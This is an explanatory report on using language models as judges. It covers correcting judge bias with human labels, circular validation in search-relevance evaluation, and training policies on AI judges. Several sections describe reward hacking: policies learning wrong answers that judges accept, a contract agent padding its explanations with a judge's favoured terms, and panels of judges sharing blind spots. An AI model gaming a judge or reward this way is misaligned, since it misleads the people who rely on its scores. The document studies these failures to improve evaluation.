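### How many human labels can a judge save?

A developer can correct a judge's bias without having people rate everything. In the style example, suppose the judge compares 10,000 pairs and gives the new policy 69% of the wins. People then rate a random 400 of these pairs and give the new policy 50%, while the judge's figure for the same 400 is 69%. The developer subtracts the difference of 19 points from the judge's overall figure:

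corrected score = (judge's average on all pairs) + (average of human label − judge's label on the sample).

The correction is right on average whatever the judge's preferences, but its precision depends mostly on the 400 human labels, so another million verdicts from the judge would hardly improve it.

How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones on this policy's answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that when verdicts are yes or no, the best unbiased correction needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as a study without a judge. In the style example ρ² is about 0.45, so matching a study that uses 1,000 human labels alone takes the judge plus at least about 550 human labels.

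By the main theorem, a judge that is no better than the model it grades can save at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives. The theorem applies when the judge's agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true success rate, because ρ² then can't exceed 0.5.

The reason is that a good policy makes few mistakes for the judge to find. Suppose a policy gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 100, accepting 5 of the 50 wrong answers and rejecting 95 of the right ones. Of the 140 answers it rejects, only 45 are wrong. Although its agreement is 90%, ρ² is only about 0.25, so the judge would save about a quarter of the labels.

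Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU and MT-Bench. The possible savings stayed below half except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and sampling different kinds of questions separately can sometimes beat it. The section "Which checks break the circle, and what do they cost?" covers how many labels are needed for a given precision.

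Skipping the human labels is especially risky when new models are better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, for a true score of 85, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more, for a true score of 95. The judge marks an answer right when it matches its own, so model A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's wrong answers, and model B scores 85 because it shares only 5. The better model ranks lower because it correctly answers more of the questions the judge gets wrong. Real models don't improve this neatly, but the order of the ten best models on MMLU changed substantially when Dorner and colleagues ranked them using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which were 79% accurate.

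### Is judging by a model always circular?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that using one language model to check another is "circular by construction", however good the judge is.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a statement gains warrant, meaning good grounds to believe it, only from new observations or from independently validated rules of inference. Some tools, such as sensors and database queries, observe the world, and others compute results from those observations. A language model only generates more statements, so when a judge approves an answer, the system has two generated statements and no new observation. A better model would write more convincing statements, but they still wouldn't be observations. Romanchuk and Bondar use the term "semantic laundering" for a system treating the judge's approval as an observation.

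The formal theorem is narrower because it assumes that the system treats model and tool outputs as interchangeable, accepts tool results as observations whatever their source, and lets generated statements affect what it accepts as true. Romanchuk and Bondar say that the result doesn't cover every architecture, and that a system avoids the problem if it labels model outputs and keeps them out of its observations.

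The broader claim is also too strong. In the best-of-100 calculation, the judge made no observations of its own, yet the answers it picked were 2.24 standard deviations better than average. A verdict that correlates with quality is evidence of quality, even if it comes from a model that sometimes errs at random. But evidence that the correlation exists has to come from outside the judge, from people who rate the answers or programs that test them. Doctors rely on screening tests in the same way. Someone has compared the test with a more reliable diagnosis, so its result is informative for patients like those in the comparison.

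Whether validation is circular therefore depends on which answers people have rated. Human ratings support a judge's approval of answers like those in the validation set. But when a developer trains a policy to score well with the judge and then cites those scores as evidence that the policy has improved, no human ratings show that the judge is reliable on the new answers. This is circular validation, and the 69% win rate in the style example is a case of it. Collecting human ratings of the new answers breaks the circle, even if the judge stays the same.

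Some reference labels that look like outside evidence come partly from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 directories of code. Experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with the calibrated model. All of its judges and agents also came from a single model family. Such labels can hide any preference that the judge and the labelling model share, as with the panel of AI judges that Pombal and colleagues used for medical advice.

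## What happens when the same judge picks the answers and scores them?

Search engines offer the cleanest test, because people have graded the same results that the AI judge scores. Search engines also pick passages from a fixed collection instead of writing them, so if a judge favours one engine, it can't be because the judge recognises its own prose.

### How people and a judge score a search engine

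The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government programme run annually since 1991, gives research teams a collection of passages and a set of queries. Each team's system returns a ranked list of passages for every query, and human assessors grade each passage's relevance, often from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). According to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), this grading usually takes six contractors two to four weeks per task.

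A score called NDCG sums up each ranking. In its simplest form, it adds up the grades and gives less weight to passages further down the list:

DCG = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + g₃/log₂4 + …,

where g₁ is the grade of the first passage, g₂ of the second, and so on. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives the NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1.

Umbrela is an AI judge that grades search results in place of the assessors. It is an open-source reproduction of a grader that Microsoft uses for Bing, and it normally runs on GPT-4o. A search system can also use Umbrela as a re-ranker, sorting its results by Umbrela's grades before returning them.

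Suppose a query has three passages, A, B and C. People grade them 3, 1 and 0, while Umbrela grades them 1, 3 and 0.

| Order of the passages | Score from people | Score from Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, B (the system's original order) | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| B, A, C (sorted by Umbrela's grades) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C (sorted by people's grades) | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Re-ranking the list with Umbrela raises its score by 0.41 when Umbrela does the scoring, but by only 0.14 when people do. Umbrela also scores its own ordering higher than the one people consider perfect. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* describes this as setting the model "as a ceiling on performance", because a system that ranks better than the judge will appear to rank worse.

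### Umbrela as both re-ranker and judge

In 2024, 75 systems took part in a TREC task on finding passages for AI-written answers. The organisers compared Umbrela's ranking of the systems with the human assessors' and concluded that Umbrela could replace the assessors. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is

τ = 1 − 2d,

where d is the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones have a tau of about 0.

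The organisers found a tau of 0.89 across all 75 systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024) objected in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that very weak systems make a high tau easy to achieve. Tau fell to 0.84 without the worst 15 systems and to 0.51 among the 20 that people scored highest. In that top group, people and Umbrela disagreed on the order of about a quarter of the pairs.

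Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used Umbrela as a re-ranker. They sorted each system's results by the organisers' Umbrela grades, then scored the new lists with both those grades and the human ones.

| Systems compared | Tau, original lists | Tau, lists re-ranked by Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
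| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

Among the top 60 systems, disagreement rose from 8% to 18% of pairs. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 with Umbrela, which would leave almost no room for improvement, but people scored the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72.

Re-ranking consistently raised the systems' scores from people too, so the re-ranked lists were better, but Umbrela's scores overstated the gain. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) presents the same simulation and encourages developers to adopt this kind of re-ranking.

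The drop in tau is harder to interpret. Once every system sorts its results by the same grades, the systems differ only in which passages they found, so they become more alike. The twelve best were within 0.04 of one another on human scores, and people had graded passages for only 27 queries, so even an independent judge might have struggled to match the human order. The tau of −0.40 also comes from just ten pairs of systems, seven of them ranked in opposite orders. Umbrela was already poor at ordering the best systems before any re-ranking, so circularity can't be the only reason it ordered them poorly afterward.

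Two submissions from Clarke's team show that using a judge inside a system can help a lot or very little. One used a language model to re-rank the organisers' baseline results, which moved them from ninth to fourth when people judged and from seventh to third when Umbrela did. The team designed the other to exploit automatic scoring. It pooled the top 20 results from 15 rankers, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had the model compare the best in pairs. Umbrela ranked this system fifth, while people ranked it 28th. The team's prompt was different from Umbrela's, so keeping a judge's prompt secret may do little to prevent this kind of exploitation.

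### Does it have to be the same judge?

A judge can also inflate the scores of systems built on other models. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, had seven model-based rankers reorder the top 100 results from BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. They also built an "ideal" ranker that sorted the same results by the human assessors' grades. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the lists. These are some of the scores for the 43 queries from 2019:

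| Ranker | Score from people | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Weakest model-based ranker (FLAN-T5-XXL) | 0.673 | 0.881 |
| Best model-based ranker (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Ideal ranker | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored all seven model-based rankers above the ideal one, and did so again on 54 queries from 2020. When Balog and colleagues damaged the ideal lists in five controlled ways, the judge ordered the ideal and damaged versions fairly well, with a tau of 0.60 for 2019 and 0.87 for 2020. But it couldn't compare lists of different kinds, and tau fell to 0.08 and 0.14 when BM25 and the model-based rankers were included.

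Some of the reversal comes from the experiment's design. The ideal ranker was bound to score highest on the human grades, because it sorts by those grades and repeats any mistakes in them. A judge that corrected those mistakes would give it a lower score. The experiment shows that the judge's grades were closer to the model-based rankings than to the human ones, but it doesn't show that the human grades were always right.

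BM25 uses no language model, yet the judge scored it 0.21 higher than people did. General leniency like this could also explain some of the gap between 0.95 and roughly 0.70 in the Umbrela experiment, although the judge and the queries were different.

Writing style doesn't seem to explain the bias towards model-based rankers. The passages came from a collection that predates modern AI writing tools, and when Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite passages from 4,000 query–passage pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't grade the new versions any higher. The rankers and the judge seem to assess relevance in similar ways, whoever wrote the passages. All the models involved came from Google, so the study can't show whether this is also true of other developers' judges.

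In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight re-rankers as judges. In roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons, the re-rankers agreed with human assessors at least as well as Umbrela did, which supports the view that ranking and judging are the same task. Each re-ranker tended to score its own results highest. This is almost guaranteed, because each re-ranker sorts passages by its own score and then counts those with high enough scores as relevant.

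The scores for other re-rankers are more informative. Judges based on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLLaMA each ranked their own results first and the other's second. The RankLLaMA and monoT5 families tended to rate each other second-best and Rank1, which reasons before answering, much lower.

Rank1 also scored lower when people graded the passages, but those scores may be unfair. Assessors usually grade only passages that the systems in the original competition ranked highly. For the 2019 queries, they had graded 96% of the passages in the smaller RankLLaMA's top ten but only 85% of those in the smallest Rank1 model's. Meng and colleagues think many of Rank1's ungraded passages were relevant. Human grades can therefore also penalise a new kind of system for finding passages that older systems missed.

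### The case for model assessors

Supporters of model assessors can point to gaps like these, which a judge could fill cheaply. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, add that judges could help with new topics and with languages that have few human assessors. They collected 42 sets of model-made grades from eight teams and found that many of the methods ranked systems consistently, though their absolute scores differed. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) found that replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek V3 gave very similar performance, while Llama 3.3 70B performed somewhat worse.

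Microsoft has gone furthest in using a model as a grader in practice. Balog and colleagues describe how it chose a prompt for Bing's grader by comparing the grades with feedback from real searchers, and found the model substantially better than outside human graders. Microsoft regularly checks the model against trained assessors. Those checks are more important because it has also retrained parts of Bing on model-generated labels.

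The two sides mostly disagree about what a high correlation proves. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) reported a tau of 0.86 with the older GPT-3.5, close to the figure that led the 2024 organisers to endorse Umbrela, but argued against giving up human assessors. Both correlations come mainly from systems that didn't use the judge, so they are good evidence about such systems. Clarke and Dietz broadly reproduced the 2024 result but argued that it wouldn't hold for future systems.

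Dietz and colleagues, who include researchers from Microsoft and the design company Canva, take a middle position. They accept AI judges in research papers under three conditions:

- Someone has recently validated the judge against real users' judgements, and the study also uses other kinds of measures.
- The judge hasn't influenced the development of the systems, and the researchers can show that they have reduced the risk of circularity.
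- The researchers have measured and dealt with the judge's likely biases.

The second condition will be hard to meet if developers follow the same paper's advice to re-rank with AI judges. Canva's search evaluation avoids this problem. A language model invents a document and a query someone might use to find it again, so the right answer is known from the start. The search system contains no language model, and changes that score well go on to tests with real users.

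Balog and colleagues would use AI judges to make better use of human assessors' time, for example by choosing which systems humans should evaluate. TREC has also kept its human assessors. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes human grading alongside a new task in which teams submit their own relevance grades. But the human grades now depend partly on a model, because assessors grade a passage by how many parts of the query it covers, and GPT-4.1 drafts the list of parts before people review it.

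### An agent that learned the judge's phrasing

In the search experiments, optimising for the judge also improved the results for people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, published in September 2026, describes a case with no such benefit. One language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for an agent that checks contract clauses for violations. An AI judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. In response, the rewriting model had the agent begin every explanation with a stock preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding violations.

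A re-ranker can only reorder existing passages, so it has to put something the judge considers relevant near the top. The contract agent could write anything, and adding the right words was easier than reviewing clauses better.

The evidence for this case is very thin. The paper has one author, reports single runs, and releases no code or data. Most of its test sets have fewer than 20 cases. None of the test-set sizes it lists could produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two figures probably cover different numbers of cases, such as 3 out of 13 and 12 out of 15.

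The same paper describes a separate attempt to improve a judge of code quality by rewriting its instructions. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's output and silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because the human scores were generally closer to 3 than the judge's had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the broken instructions until a person noticed.

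A later version of the code judge exactly matched the human scores in 80% of the cases used to tune it. The paper gives the number of those cases as 15 in one place and ten in another. Across all 54 cases, the judge matched the reference scores 51.9% of the time, which implies 41% to 45% on the cases it wasn't tuned on, depending on which count is right. Some of that drop may have occurred because a model, rather than people, had scored most of the remaining cases.

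## Can training find wrong answers that a judge accepts?

Training can find wrong answers that a judge accepts, and several experiments from 2026 recorded this. People can't rate every answer produced during training, so researchers use a better measure than the judge, such as an answer key or a stronger model, and keep it out of the training.

### A measure that training never uses

Many of these experiments build on the method Gao, Schulman and Hilton used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy for a proxy's score, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the highest-scoring of n answers, and scored the results with the gold model.

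The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept climbing. For best-of-n selection, the change in the gold score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and has disappeared entirely at twice that distance. The distance grows slowly, from about 2.4 for the best of 1,000 answers to 3.2 for the best of 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed higher gold scores.

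If the proxies' errors had been purely random, like those in the earlier best-of-100 calculation, the gold score would have kept rising instead of falling. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxies had learned from, where the proxy's score no longer followed the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the method with a much larger gold model of 70 billion parameters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

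√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K = d² is how far the policy may move. When data is the tighter limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter. Letting the policy move further without collecting more data adds nothing, and risks the kind of fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

Gao and colleagues cautioned that a gold model's scores aren't the same as what people want, and that reward models may resemble one another so much that the results don't carry over to human raters. They also warned that stronger policies might actively manipulate a proxy, which theirs were too weak to do.

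### A model that marks its own maths

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used an answer key as the hidden measure, which avoids the first of those problems. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the task was GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Each round of training worked like this:

1. The model answers each of 128 questions four times.
2. The same model judges every answer without seeing the answer key, and accepts or rejects it.
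3. Where it has accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, training makes the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Zhou then checked the model's answers to 1,319 other questions against the answer key. Zhou made the model reply in a fixed format with its reasoning mode off, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to catch.

Averaged over three runs, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, the judge kept accepting about 90% of the answers and accuracy stayed flat.

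Because one model was both policy and judge, training might have just made it a more lenient judge. Zhou checked this by having the original, untrained judge grade the new answers on a subset of 128 questions. That judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. Greater length doesn't explain the increase, since the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before.

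Zhou also ran a control with the same training algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by three points. In the same comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 points without improving accuracy. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval.

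### How large can the gap get?

Suppose a policy answers a share a of the questions correctly. The judge accepts a share f of the wrong answers (its false-positive rate) and rejects a share m of the right ones (its false-negative rate). Its pass rate is then

a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f,

and subtracting the true accuracy a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − am.

Before training, Zhou's policy had an accuracy of 0.209, and the judge had a false-positive rate of 0.651 and a false-negative rate of 0.036. The judge's acceptance rate therefore exceeded the policy's accuracy by 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. After training, this gap averaged 0.735. More than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training because the judge already accepted most wrong answers.

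Since f is at most 1 and m is at least 0, the gap is at most 1 − a. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but if accuracy and pass rate are measured on the same answers, no experiment could violate it, because a judge can't pass more than 100% of them. The useful finding is how close training came to the bound.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap (points) | Gap after training (points) | Wrong answers accepted after training |
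|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | not given |

The gap was small or even negative when the policy was usually right. This is reassuring for measuring the policy's accuracy, but less so for training. In the third row, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the gap looks small because the policy made few mistakes.

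### Do other judges accept the same answers?

Zhou next gave the policy's answers to judges that were not used in training. The table shows one of the three runs, and its last column is calculated from the other figures in the paper.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after | Right answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
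| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 48.0% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 76.4% | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 63.8% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers than before, although the policy had learned only from the Qwen3-4B judge. Even a panel that required all three model families to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and its average over the three runs was 65%. At these rates, about 23% of the answers that passed the panel were right, compared with about 20% of answers picked at random, so the panel's approval was only weak evidence that an answer was right.

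Much of the panel's failure came from the leniency of its individual judges. If their errors had been unrelated, they would still have jointly accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or about 47%, of the wrong answers. The remaining 8 percentage points of the panel's acceptance rate came from the judges tending to accept the same wrong answers. Still, training had produced some errors that fooled judges from every family. All three judges newly accepted a wrong answer on 255 questions, and on 117 of these, none had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

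Using the panel as the reward made things worse. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges together, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the policy's true accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that wasn't used in this training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge accepted wrong answers even though it could solve 93% of the problems when it worked on them alone. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to solve the problem itself and to reject an answer if unsure.

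Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted an acceptance only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. The sample had only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is a single mistake. However, when Zhou hid the policy's answer and tested all 1,319 questions, the rate was again between 1.0% and 1.2%.

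A judge that solves problems independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed the share of those problems it gets wrong, which was about 7% here. The 71.9% rate means that seeing the answer swayed the judge, even though it was told to solve the problem first.

The method also avoided the inflation when used as a reward. When the judge had to solve each problem blind, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training. But the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the reward didn't teach it much maths.

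These conditions were unusually favourable to the method. The policy and the judge were the same model, but the policy got only about a fifth of the problems right because Zhou had suppressed its reasoning. A judge will rarely be so much better at the task than the policy it grades. Being able to write more may also have helped the judge that solved the problem first. In a later test with a policy built on Google's Gemma, that judge had its reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), while the ordinary judge could write at most 256.

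Having the judge answer first can widen the gap when the judge can't do the task. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then had a judge pick the best and used hidden tests as the true measure. Answering first widened the gap from 58.8 points to 63.7 when Qwen3-1.7B was the judge, but narrowed it from 37.8 points to 22.7 when the judge was the more capable Qwen3-8B. The method also needs final answers that a program can match, so it doesn't carry over directly to essays or advice.

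### Does this happen with stronger models?

Zhou's experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters, and the largest gaps appeared only when reasoning was suppressed. The coding test is partial evidence that large gaps don't require suppression, because the policy there reasoned normally. As the number of programs to choose from grew from 1 to 16, the gap rose from 20 to 58.8 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The inflation also doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the maths training with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

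Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult maths problems and let it reason freely. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems itself. The researchers tracked the trained model's accuracy with a hidden answer key.

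The policy started slightly below the judge's level and its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, so a judge can train a policy that outperforms it. The policy's accuracy then declined while its reward kept rising. A policy trained directly on the answer key peaked at 77.3%. Without a key, the developer would have seen only the rising reward and couldn't have known when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also found that the decline came sooner when the judge was weaker, and when it compared two solutions instead of grading one, because in comparisons it based its choices on things other than correctness. Pombal and colleagues similarly found stronger self-preference in pairwise comparison, though the judge in Kenton's study was judging another model's work. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) could usually predict which error training would exploit first by multiplying how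 often the policy already produced each error by how often the judge accepted it. They saw exploitation only on hard prompts.

A better judge can help a lot. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using a judge that marked which rubric criteria each answer met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same criteria without affecting the training. At regular intervals, the team counted how many of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by the whole panel.

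| Judge used in training | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits rejected by the panel, medicine | New credits rejected by the panel, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% (medicine), 76% (science) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The medical policy's score on the separate HealthBench benchmark peaked partway through training, then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended.

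Even training with the stronger judge didn't guarantee better answers overall. When Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges compare answers without the rubric, the judges preferred the untrained model's answers. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

### When the hidden measure fails too

Unlike an answer key, a gold model can be misled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, ran into this problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge to score answers to a wide range of requests on a scale of 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores, some immediately and others after reasoning first.

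The team measured agreement on 738 other answers, using a chance-corrected scale where 100 is perfect. They then trained policies with each judge for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's score by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.72 | Fell |
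| 8B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 85.99 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.94 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.34 | Rose |

The policies trained with non-reasoning judges repeated the pattern from 2022. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while the gold judge scored them lower and lower, and using larger judges only delayed this.

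A judge's agreement on the validation set didn't predict whether its policy got worse. The judge with the highest agreement, 89.72, was among those whose policies got worse, and two judges with almost identical agreement, 85.94 and 85.99, led to opposite results.

The gold judge gave high scores to policies trained with reasoning judges that had learned from its reasoning. Those scores rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues then read 100 answers from one of these policies, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B judge. The answers were useless to a reader, because the policy had learned to get high scores from the judge without doing what the user asked.

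The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Judged by this benchmark alone, a small open model would be among the best creative writers available. The gold judge still rated these answers highly after its instructions were rewritten to target them.

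Oddly, the safer judges here were those fooled by answers that did not fool the gold judge, because its scores exposed their policies' decline. Policies trained against the other judges also learned to fool the gold judge, plausibly because those judges had copied it closely enough to inherit its weaknesses. If so, treating the gold judge's approval as proof of quality would be circular validation, even though that judge never supplied a reward during policy training.

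Policies built on two Qwen models didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard. The gold judge and GPT-4.1 are also both OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses that other developers' judges don't have. Still, the result is a concrete example of the concern Gao and colleagues raised in 2022, that when the hidden measure is itself a model, it can fail along with the judge.

### Shared blind spots and self-preference

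A judge has a blind spot if it accepts some kind of bad answer, whoever wrote it. Self-preference differs because it depends on the judge having written the answer. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a Llama policy won approval from judges built on Qwen and OpenAI models, so none of them was rating its own writing. In Zhou's experiment, Gemma accepted 92% of the trained Qwen policy's wrong answers and the Qwen judge accepted 91%, so the Qwen judge was no more lenient than Gemma.

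A developer could therefore test a judge for self-preference, find none, and still train a policy that exploits the judge. Switching to another company's judge, or adding one as a second check, may not remove the blind spot.

Even the strongest judges can make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

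If two judges were each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.64% of pairs. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5%, so when one judge made a mistake, the other would make it too about 60% of the time. Some of this overlap could come from faulty reference labels, which would make accurate judges look wrong on the same pairs.

Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation ρ between n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

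effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For the three judges, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine judges from seven model families and got about 2.2. Its reference labels were more reliable, because 100 people had labelled each of its 1,000 examples, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 51 examples, all nine judges disagreed with the human majority, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine judges were unanimous, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time.

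Neither study used answers from a policy trained to score well with a judge. Zhou's results suggest that a panel would do worse on such answers, because training moves the policy towards answers that the judges misjudge in the same way.

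## Does a model trained on AI feedback take on the judge's tastes?

A policy trained on AI feedback picks up features that its judge rewards, at least in the small models that researchers have tested most closely. It is harder to tell whether people lose anything as a result. In the experiments by Zhou and by Liu and colleagues, policies learned to give bad answers that a judge accepted but that an answer key or a careful reader could expose. A policy that has learned its judge's preferred style, though, may still give good answers.

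### A model that judged its own arguments

The most direct test comes from Google DeepMind. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried to improve a model's moral judgement by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties. Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, argued each dilemma from five ethical positions, such as Kantian and utilitarian ethics. For each of the resulting 780 prompts, training worked like this:

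1. The model writes eight answers.
2. The same model compares all 28 pairs of answers in both orders. It gives separate verdicts on logic, rhetoric (how persuasive the argument is), dialectic (whether it helps to resolve the issue reasonably) and overall quality.
3. The overall verdicts become the reward. If a verdict changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
4. Training makes the winning answers more likely, with a penalty for being longer than the other answers in the group.

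Because one model did both jobs, every training step changed the judge as well as the policy.

The team first validated the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that people had rated. It gave the same verdict in both orders on 66.5% of the pairs, and on those it chose the argument people preferred 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 93.3% where people strongly preferred one argument, but only 55.0% where they had almost no preference. A much larger Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate, at 80.4%, though it was consistent on far more pairs. Many developers would have accepted the small judge based on these figures.

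### What the training changed

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared answers from the first and second passes through the dilemmas. In the second pass, words such as "must" and "should" became between 24% and 49% more frequent, depending on the ethical position. Words that introduce reasons or concessions, such as "because" and "although", became rarer. Of the 101 features of language and layout measured, words such as "must" and "should" were the most strongly rewarded. Features that changed in all three versions of the training and had a clear link to the reward moved in the rewarded direction 82% of the time.

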